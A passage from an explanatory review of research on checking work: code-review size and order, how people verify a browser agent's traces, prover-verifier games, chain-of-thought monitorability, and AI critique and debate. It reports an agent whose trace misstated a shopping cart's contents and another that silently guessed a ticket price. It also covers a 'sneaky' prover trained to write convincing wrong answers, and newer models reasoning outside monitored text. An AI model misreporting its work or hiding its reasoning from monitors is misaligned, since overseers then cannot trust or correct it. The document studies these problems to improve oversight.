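Reviewing speed may matter more. People spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change (about 4 lines a minute), 24 minutes on the large 490-line change (21 lines a minute) and 27 minutes on the large 233-line change (9 lines a minute). Part of the difference in speed is due to the fixed time it takes to get started, and much of the 490-line change was code that had only moved. But review time was the strongest predictor of how many defects a person found, with roughly one more for every extra 15 minutes. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether people found less in large changes because they were overloaded, read faster or cared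 less.

If reading speed is the main cause, small batches help only when reviewers read them more slowly. This would fit the JPacman result, in which splitting changed neither the time people took nor the number of defects they found. It also means that comparing a small change with a different large one cannot show the effect of splitting the large one, because a reviewer given six small changes still has to read all six and may read the last of them quickly.

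Some defects also become harder to find if splitting puts the relevant lines in different batches. Baum and colleagues measured how many letters people could remember while doing arithmetic, a standard test of working memory. People with higher scores tended to find more of the defects that required connecting several places in the code, although the relationship was weak. There was practically no relationship for other defects. In the shop's refund code, someone who forgets the details of the restocking fee before reaching the delivery rule may not notice that both deduct the same $5.

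### The order in which people read

Most review tools list files alphabetically. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2017) developed a theory of which order would work better. They interviewed 12 developers, analysed logs of 292 reviews at one company and surveyed 201 reviewers. Their main principles are to put related parts next to each other, to provide information before the reviewer needs it, and to follow a rule the reviewer can understand. The first takes priority over the second if they conflict. For the shop, this would mean showing the fee calculation beside its test and the e-mail that tells customers the amount, whatever the files are called.

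The theory predicts that a better order will never make reviewers less efficient and will sometimes make them more efficient. The evidence for it is mostly about reviewers' preferences. For example, 102 of 123 survey respondents preferred an order that kept related parts together. No reviewers in that research searched for known defects under different orders.

The later experiment with 50 people did test this. Each person reviewed two large changes, one in an order that was better according to the theory and one in an order that was worse. Among the 18 people whose two orders both kept each file in one piece, the median was 8.7 defects found per hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse, with a p-value of 0.11. Another 18 people saw orders that could break files up. Their median was also higher with the better order, at 9.4 against 7.0, but their mean was slightly higher with the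 worse one. Baum and colleagues drew no reliable conclusion, and they had fewer participants than the 60 they had calculated they needed. Of the 50 reviewers, 26 found the change in the worse order more complicated, and 13 found the other change more so.

There is better evidence that reviewers are more likely to miss a defect when its file comes last. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) gave 106 people a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped those two files for about half of the participants. One defect denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation promised it to levels 2 to 4. It was found by 34 of 56 people (61%) when its file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the other defect, a missing instruction that led to the wrong shipping cost,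 the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet almost three quarters of them said afterwards that the file's position had not affected whether they found the discount defect. People may therefore be unable to correct for this bias, because they do not notice it. An author can put the riskiest file first, but some file will still be last, which is a reason to keep the number of files small.

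The effect may be weaker in ordinary projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed several files and checked which files later needed a bug fix. The share needing one rose only from 56.7% of files in first position to 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The files were listed alphabetically, so those near the end may differ in kind from those near the start, and even this small difference may not be due to reviewers' attention.

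### Checking an agent that uses a web browser

In these experiments a person could, in principle, check every changed line. An agent that operates a web browser is harder to check, because it delivers an answer or a filled shopping cart together with a long trace of pages visited and buttons pressed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight participants in the second study had also taken part in the first.

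In the first study, people set the agent three tasks at the same time. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final results were wrong in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium

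In the failed pizza order, according to the trace, the agent had added three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

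These figures measure what the person and the agent achieved together. They are not miss rates, because some people noticed a fault and accepted it. One participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. Another realised that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study shows that a complete trace can contain evidence of an error without the user acting on it. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

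### Three ways to summarise a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the trace. *Flowchart* drew the agent's main steps in sequence. *Citation* explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. *Specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked each as met or not, and then listed the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one requirement might be that the calculation covers four visits, and one assumption might be that the family lives outside the state.

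The researchers made the summaries by hand, so they tested the idea but not software that could produce such summaries. People looked at finished tasks and decided whether each result was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. With each design, they saw two incorrect results and one correct one.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
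| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Specification did best, but it beat Flowchart by only six judgements on wrong results. Each design had its own tasks, so the Specification tasks may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer with Specification, and the extra time may have helped, as it seemed to in the code reviews. Participants liked Specification slightly more than Citation on average. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the original trace came first because it had the most detail.

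### Faster and more confident, but no fewer misses

The third study combined the best ideas into one interface and compared it with the standard trace. The new interface linked each requirement and assumption to the matching line of the trace and the matching screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four results, two right and two wrong, with each interface. They had about five minutes per result and could look things up in the browser.

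Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the standard trace and 77.1% with the new interface. The published percentages and averages make it possible to work out the counts behind them:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results accepted (miss rate) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Right results rejected (false-alarm rate) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all results | 233 s | 221 s |
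| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface did not reduce misses. The entire gain in accuracy came from two right results that people would otherwise have rejected. The interface did change how confident people were in their mistakes. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong result were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful sign that a result needed another look. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident, so low confidence was no longer a useful sign.

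Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary. For two separate sets of scores it is

g = (1 − 3/(4f − 1)) × (M₁ − M₂)/s

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation pooled from both sets, and f is the total number of scores minus two. The first factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For confidence in missed errors, the averages differ by 1.18 points and s is about 1.35, so the ratio is 0.88. With 11 scores in each set, f is 20 and the correction is 0.96, which gives g = 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

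The other main effects were g = 0.18 for overall accuracy and g = −0.65 for the time people took to correctly reject a wrong result. The minus sign means that they were faster with the new interface. Across all results, the reduction in time was small (g = −0.29).

With 12 people, none of these estimates is precise. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, so the new interface could have made people moderately worse at judging results or much better. The interval for error-finding time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so people may not have found errors any faster. The interval for confidence runs from almost exactly zero to 1.88. The intervals for error-finding time and confidence are probably too narrow, because they treat each judgement as independent when some came from the same person.

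An experiment in which 12 people try both versions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Small studies are much better for discovering that a problem exists. If a flaw in an interface affects one user in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 participants will run into it. These studies are therefore good evidence that people overlook an agent's assumptions and trust plausible summaries, but poor evidence of how often they do. The increase in misplaced confidence should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone relies on the estimate of 0.85.

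The participants were also unusual in that they worked for a technology company and had used agents before. Many redid parts of the task in the browser to check it, but several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might miss more errors. The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and newer models have since overtaken both.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

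When people in the second study accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. Six of the 12 gave this kind of reason. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that a summary of the process encourages people to judge the plan, when the error is in how the agent carried out a step.

In the aquarium task, for example, a sensible plan is to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, look up the price of the annual passes and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the child's price on the website or guessed it. The flowchart should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of the answer, but a reader who would have used the same method may feel that they have checked the result. The line "assumed a child's ticket costs $20" would be more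 useful, because it would appear only if the agent had guessed.

In the shop example, an agent might report that it read the refund policy, wrote the restocking rule, added tests and ran them all successfully. All of this could be true even if the code charges the fee on unopened boxes instead of opened ones, provided the agent made the same mistake in the test. The statement "Opened box: $5 fee. Unopened box: no fee" is shorter and easier to compare with the code's output.

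Supporting evidence can mislead reviewers in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display contained a screenshot for every point they could think of. They had not always opened all the screenshots, and the displays showed only the route the agent had taken. One participant in the third study said they could check individual facts, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

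Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the highly visible green ticks in the final interface may have contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly stated that a requirement was met, the reviewer still saw a tick. In Lean, by contrast, a green checkmark means that a separate program has checked every step of the proof.

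The explanation is plausible and fits Palod and colleagues' finding that a one-sided argument for an answer made people accept it more often, whether or not it was correct. But none of the three studies tested the explanation directly. It comes mainly from the reasons people gave, and people don't always know what influenced them, as the experiment on file position showed. In the third study, participants also mentioned the sensible plan when their judgments were right. A direct test would keep the answer and its error the same and vary only how reasonable the process looked.

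Removing the process altogether is not a good solution either, because participants used it to find errors as well as to excuse them, and some felt lost without it. With Specification they went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation. Showing the requirements and assumptions first, with a link from each to the evidence, seems a reasonable compromise, provided something other than the agent decides which requirements are ticked. Besides changing the display, researchers have trained models to write answers that are easier to check.

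### Working alongside a model

People may produce work with a model's help rather than decide whether to accept finished work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report, evaluating a vendor's contract or analysing a test of two versions of a product. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no model. Experienced professionals then graded the results on a scale up to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

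Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, and task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress. But on the analytical and writing tasks, better models did not raise the grades of people working with them, which stayed at around 4.3. The models' unassisted answers kept improving, and the best scored above 6. People improved on what a weak model could do alone, but their work with a strong model was worse than the model's own answer.

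Merali suggests that people work until the result seems good enough and then stop. The payment scheme gave participants no reason to aim higher than 5, but 4.3 is below even that, which means many of them either misjudged the quality of their work or decided that the bonus was not worth the effort.

The experiment did not measure reviewability, because participants never had to accept or reject finished work. They chose what to ask, which parts of the answer to use and what to rewrite. The quality could have been lost at any of these steps, and the experiment cannot show at which. For example, someone who asks for only half of what a task needs will get a poor result even if they judge the answer perfectly.

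If the loss came from rewriting, however, it would resemble a false alarm, since people would be replacing sound passages because they did not recognise them as better than their own. A team that tracked only missed errors would overlook this harm from review. An experiment could measure it by giving people finished drafts of known quality, letting them accept, reject or edit each one, and calculating the share of good drafts that they made worse.

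## Experiments on models: making output easier to check

How well people can check a model's work depends partly on how the model writes it up, and training can make the writing worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school maths problems. They rewarded it only for correct answers, so hardly anything in the training kept its text readable. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

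People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. They made nearly twice as many errors on the most heavily trained model's solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The decline was steepest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a reviewer is most useful.

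### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model whose solutions a weaker reader could check. They call the model that writes solutions the *prover* and the model that judges them the *verifier*. They define checkability by two properties:

- *Completeness*: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of these solutions.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same model family could write.

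Let h(x) be the prover's solution to problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z is correct and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Completeness requires c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x. Soundness requires v(x, s(x)) = 0 whenever c(x, s(x)) = 0, for every prover s in the family.

Soundness also covers wrong solutions that a model wrote specifically to look right, so it requires more than a low miss rate on ordinary mistakes. The shop's developer would have to notice the reversed fee even if the agent had written the code, the tests and the summary to fit the wrong rule. The requirement is limited to one model family, so the verifier only has to handle wrong solutions that a system of the same size and design could produce.

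No real model or person meets either condition perfectly. The experiments therefore measure how often the prover is correct, how often the verifier accepts the prover's correct solutions, and how often it accepts wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks. One accepted wrong solution proves that a verifier is unsound, but a verifier that rejects every attack in the set may still accept other wrong solutions.

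### The training game

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. One model played both a *helpful* and a *sneaky* prover, depending on its instructions. Each round had two phases:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones.
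2. They then trained the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions with high scores. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions with high scores.

The sneaky prover's successes became training material for the next verifier, so the same kind of error was less likely to work twice.

In theory, the game leads to checkable solutions if the verifier commits to a rule first and the provers respond as well as they can. If the rule accepted a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would write it and the verifier would lose. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, which real models cannot do. Training may also never reach the equilibrium.

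The details of the reward mattered a great deal. The main rule subtracts the average score for a problem's solutions from each solution's score. A solution with an above-average score earns the difference if it fits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it does not. Any other solution earns −1. An alternative rule pays the score itself if the solution fits the role and −2 if it does not. Suppose four solutions to one problem score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that the average is 1.5:

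| Score | Solution | Main rule: helpful | Main rule: sneaky | Alternative: helpful | Alternative: sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | Right | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The main rule penalizes the helpful prover less for a fairly convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing right one. The alternative rule avoids this seemingly perverse result by putting correctness first, but it worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it pushed the helpful and sneaky provers into different styles, so the verifier could sort solutions by style without checking the arithmetic. A very small model could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout training under the alternative rule, but did no better than chance by the last round under the main rule.

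The verifier's size also affected the results. Training behaved similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable. For example, one solution to a question about a father's age kept repeating "useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly, and the verifier did not become harder to mislead. Better training settings might have fixed either problem. If not, a developer who wants readable output has to choose a verifier that is weaker than the prover but still able to follow its work.

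### Whether people benefited

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with at most 45 seconds for each. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, did not learn whether their judgements were correct, and worked for at most four hours. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance, as well as problems on which a prover's solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

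Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the trained model solved many more problems. None of these people had taken part in the training, and the prover had learned to write only for a small language model, so this is good evidence that legibility to a weaker model can carry over to people.

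The evidence for soundness towards people is much weaker. The wrong solutions in this test came from the prover in its helpful role, so they were ordinary mistakes. Only an earlier pilot showed people the sneaky prover's solutions. Their accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round, but the 10 participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

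Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single small flaw in an otherwise sound argument. In one example from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A late sneaky solution multiplies by five both times and gets 75 for the father's age instead of 45. The reversed condition in the refund code is the same kind of fault, and the game produced no good evidence that people get better at finding such faults.

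### The legibility tax

The checkable model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this legibility tax at 20 percentage points, with the checkable model solving 60% of problems instead of 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, the checkable model improved half as much as the model trained only for correctness. Together, these figures imply that the original model solved roughly 40%.

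A loss of 20 percentage points doubles the number of wrong solutions, from 20 in 100 to 40. To see what that means for review, suppose that people misjudge 15% of the checkable model's solutions and 30% of the other model's, and that they make errors equally often on right and wrong solutions. The 15% is invented, but the ratio of two is close to what OpenAI reported. For 100 problems, the results would be:

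| | Trained only for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 56 | 51 |
| Right solutions rejected | 24 | 9 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 14 | 34 |

The same number of errors escape with both models, because the checkable model produces twice as many wrong solutions but reviewers miss half as large a share of them. A loss of accuracy this large can therefore cancel the gain in safety. The checkable model causes fewer false alarms and takes less time to review, but a smaller amount of correct work passes review. The calculation probably understates how many errors escape from the model trained only for correctness, because people had the most trouble with its solutions to problems it often got wrong, and most of its wrong solutions come from those problems.

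Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the legibility tax. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader, so making the text readable may have made the problem harder to solve. They suggest training one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They train a *solver* only for correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A separate *translator* must rewrite each solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is given the correct answer and must write a convincing argument for a wrong one. The verifier trains on both kinds of output, as in the original game.

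This required a different definition of completeness. Kim and Lee ask only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct. Their definition leaves out the solver's accuracy, because a model can get some problems wrong and still explain its correct solutions well.

They tested the idea on a collection of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K-Aug. The solver and translator both started from Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was:

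| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax fell from 34.7 percentage points to 0.1. The 34.7-point figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its solution. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy.

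They also did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. The outputs generally became shorter and better structured, but the solver was wrong on 43% of problems, and the translator wrote up those wrong answers in the same tidy form. The reward discourages the translator from making such write-ups convincing to the verifier. The miss rate depends on whether a person would notice that the answer is wrong, which is unknown.

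For software, separating the job of writing code from the job of making it easy to check seems promising. An agent could write the refund change however works best, and a second model could divide it into six small changes and explain each one. The shop could run both versions on the same thousand past orders to confirm that they calculate the same refunds. If the original reversed a fee, the divided version would too, but the error would be in a change small enough to read.

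Training with either game requires problems with known answers, because the researchers must know which solutions to reward. Arithmetic and code with good tests provide plenty of these, but a policy memo or a negotiation has no answer key. All the results so far also come from grade-school maths, so the tax on an agent's longer work could be quite different.

### Scoring written reasoning

A translated solution explains why an answer is right, but not necessarily how the model reached it. Someone who only wants to check a sum doesn't need to know how, but a developer who wants to know why an agent edited the payment settings does. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

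At Google DeepMind, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, devised two scores for it, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the steps that this person would need to reach the same answer. A language model does the scoring, following written instructions with examples. Several of the examples answer an English question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

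| Reasoning before the answer "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the sum | 4 | 4 |
| Does the same in German | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the sum without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 | 4 | 2 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers in the sum | 2 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

To validate the scores, Emmons and colleagues damaged good reasoning. They began with one chemistry problem, replacing clear explanations with flowery language, then nonsense, then random characters, and separately deleting more and more of the steps. They adjusted the instructions until the scores came out as expected, so this stage calibrated the scoring more than it tested it.

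They then automatically damaged reasoning from difficult question sets. Encoding the text, rewriting it in an invented language or switching languages every few words cut the legibility score from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score, but the remaining text often stayed legible. So the method detects severe damage and usually identifies the kind. These checks did not compare the scores with how well human readers understood the text, which the legibility score is supposed to measure.

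Emmons and colleagues applied the method to five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. They scored everything twice, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater:

| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Coverage (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
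| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% |

Averages this high can hide a fair number of gaps. If no text lost more than one point, a coverage score of 95.3% means that about one text in five was missing something. The rater noted that some of Qwen3's texts seemed to contain an unmarked guess at a crucial step, or presented a result as remembered from a textbook. Changing the rater also moved Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the gap between most of the models, so small differences mean little. The scores are more useful for detecting a large drop, such as a developer's next model scoring 80%.

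High scores do not mean that the reasoning is correct. Emmons and colleagues scored only cases with a correct final answer, because they wanted to know whether successful reasoning was visible. Confused reasoning can still get full marks for legibility, and a text with a false argument can get full marks on both scores if it also contains the valid one. The method gives no miss rate because it includes no wrong answers for someone to accept or reject.

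The scores also do not test for deliberate deception, because they describe text that models write by default. They do not establish that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues recommend separate tests for that. They also advise against using the scores as a training target, since a model might then learn to write text that the rater scores highly but that is no easier to follow.

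The scores also ignore length, which matters to a busy reviewer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds measures of length, repetition and changes of direction. It also gives a weaker model the first part of a chain of thought and measures how well that model can continue from there. This second test is closer to the prover-verifier game because it checks whether a weaker reader can use the text, not only whether a rater finds it clear.

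### Whether the reasoning is still there

The high scores of 2025 may not apply to newer models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute based partly on 25 expert interviews, concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened. According to its summary, models still often reasoned in text that people can read, but the report identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. In December, the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found from tests of new models before release that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

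One of those results is directly relevant to coverage. The institute gave models maths problems to solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

This undermines an assumption behind the 2025 scores. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions so that a model would have to write down its reasoning to succeed. One of their sources was the AIME, an American competition that allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A model that can solve 40-minute problems without writing anything probably does not need written steps for much of the AIME. It may still write clear steps, but a correct answer no longer shows that they include the important reasoning.

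The test measures what Astra can do, not how much it leaves out in normal use. That may be changing too. In September, The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. They concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

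Training might reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar measure this by *mutual information*, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a reader thinks the refund code is equally likely to charge opened or unopened boxes, and the reasoning settles the question, the reader has gained one bit.

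The method needs no answer key or verifier. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not degraded in this way. However, reasoning can predict an output perfectly and still be wrong. For example, "I will charge the fee on unopened boxes" is highly informative about the faulty refund code, but it helps only if somebody who knows the shop's policy reads it.

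### AI help for the reviewer

Researchers have also given the reviewer AI help without changing the output. In one method, a model writes a critique that points out possible faults. In another, called debate, two models argue for different answers and a person judges. Both methods rely on the hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and that judging a specific objection is easier still.

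OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries. However, a critic can raise false alarms.

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 code changes are faulty, and an AI critic flags 8 of those and 18 of the 90 sound ones. If a developer reads only the 26 flagged changes, she saves about three quarters of the reading but misses at least two faults. Only 31% of the flags are justified, so she may start to dismiss them. If she reads all 100 changes and uses the critiques as a guide, she may miss fewer faults, but she saves little time. The same critic can therefore help her review more changes or miss fewer faults, depending on how she uses it.

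Critics also need practice on realistic errors. The sneaky prover could supply them, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest, because the errors in its later solutions are hard to spot.

The evidence on debate is mixed. According to Kirchner and colleagues, a 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make judges working under a time limit more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debaters trained only to be persuasive helped non-expert judges, both human and AI.

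Most of this research used questions about a fictional story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters supported their arguments with verified quotations from the story, so the judge could settle many disputes by comparing quotations. A reviewer of an agent's work more often can see everything but lacks the skill to tell whether it is right.

The 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closer to that situation because it used hard entrance-exam problems. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw only an argument in favour, but they still accepted nearly half.

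A critic of code has an advantage over a critic of exam answers, because it can attach a test to its objection. If the critic tells a developer, "Return an unopened box and the code deducts $5," she can check that in seconds, whether or not she trusts the critic. If it says only that "the fee condition looks reversed," she has to weigh one model's opinion against another's.

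## Repository data: change size, description and review effort

In the experiments, researchers knew which work was faulty because they had planted the errors or had an answer key. Code repositories hold records of far more reviews, by people doing their ordinary jobs, but nobody has a list of the faults in each change. Researchers have to use the recorded comments, approvals, corrections and dates to work out how a review went.

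### The limit of 200 to 400 lines

The best-known advice on batch size is to show a reviewer no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* presents this as the "400-Line Rule". The advice goes back to a ten-month study at Cisco Systems, ending in May 2006, in which 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to the company's conferencing software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. The developers used Code Collaborator, a review tool made and sold by Smart Bear Software, which also analysed the data and published the results.

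Smart Bear judged the reviews by *defect density*, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. The density dropped sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines, and the company concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the maximum. It also advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear derived its third rule, to stop after an hour, from the other two, although it says many other studies support the rule.

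Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* goes through the full report. Smart Bear did not fully trust the defect records in its tool, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. It counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. It found none in 61% of these reviews, so the curve behind the famous limit depends on about 117 reviews.

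The measure itself is a bigger problem. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so Smart Bear could not calculate a miss rate. A large change that mostly moves existing code may simply have fewer faults per line to find. Defect density also falls as changes get larger unless reviewers find proportionally more. Conley reports that the number of defects found per hour hardly depended on size, and that the report told readers to expect about 15. If a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour and spends an hour on every change, the results are:

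| Lines in the change | Defects found | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 150 |
| 200 | 15 | 75 |
| 400 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 800 | 15 | 18.75 |

The density halves each time the size doubles, with no sudden drop at 200 or 400 lines. The reviewer in this example works equally well on every change but spends less time on each line of a large one. With two hours for the 800 lines, they would find 30 defects, unless tiredness slowed them down. Baum and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since review time was the strongest predictor of how many defects people found. The Cisco data are therefore reasonable evidence against rushing through large changes, but weak evidence for a boundary at any particular number of lines.

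SmartBear, the seller, has since strengthened the claim and now advertises a white paper in which defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines. Duerschmid also cites a 2025 study by Mariotto and colleagues, in which 66% to 75% of all defects were found in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that reviewers do best at that size, because most defects would also be found there if most of the code arrived in pull requests of that size.

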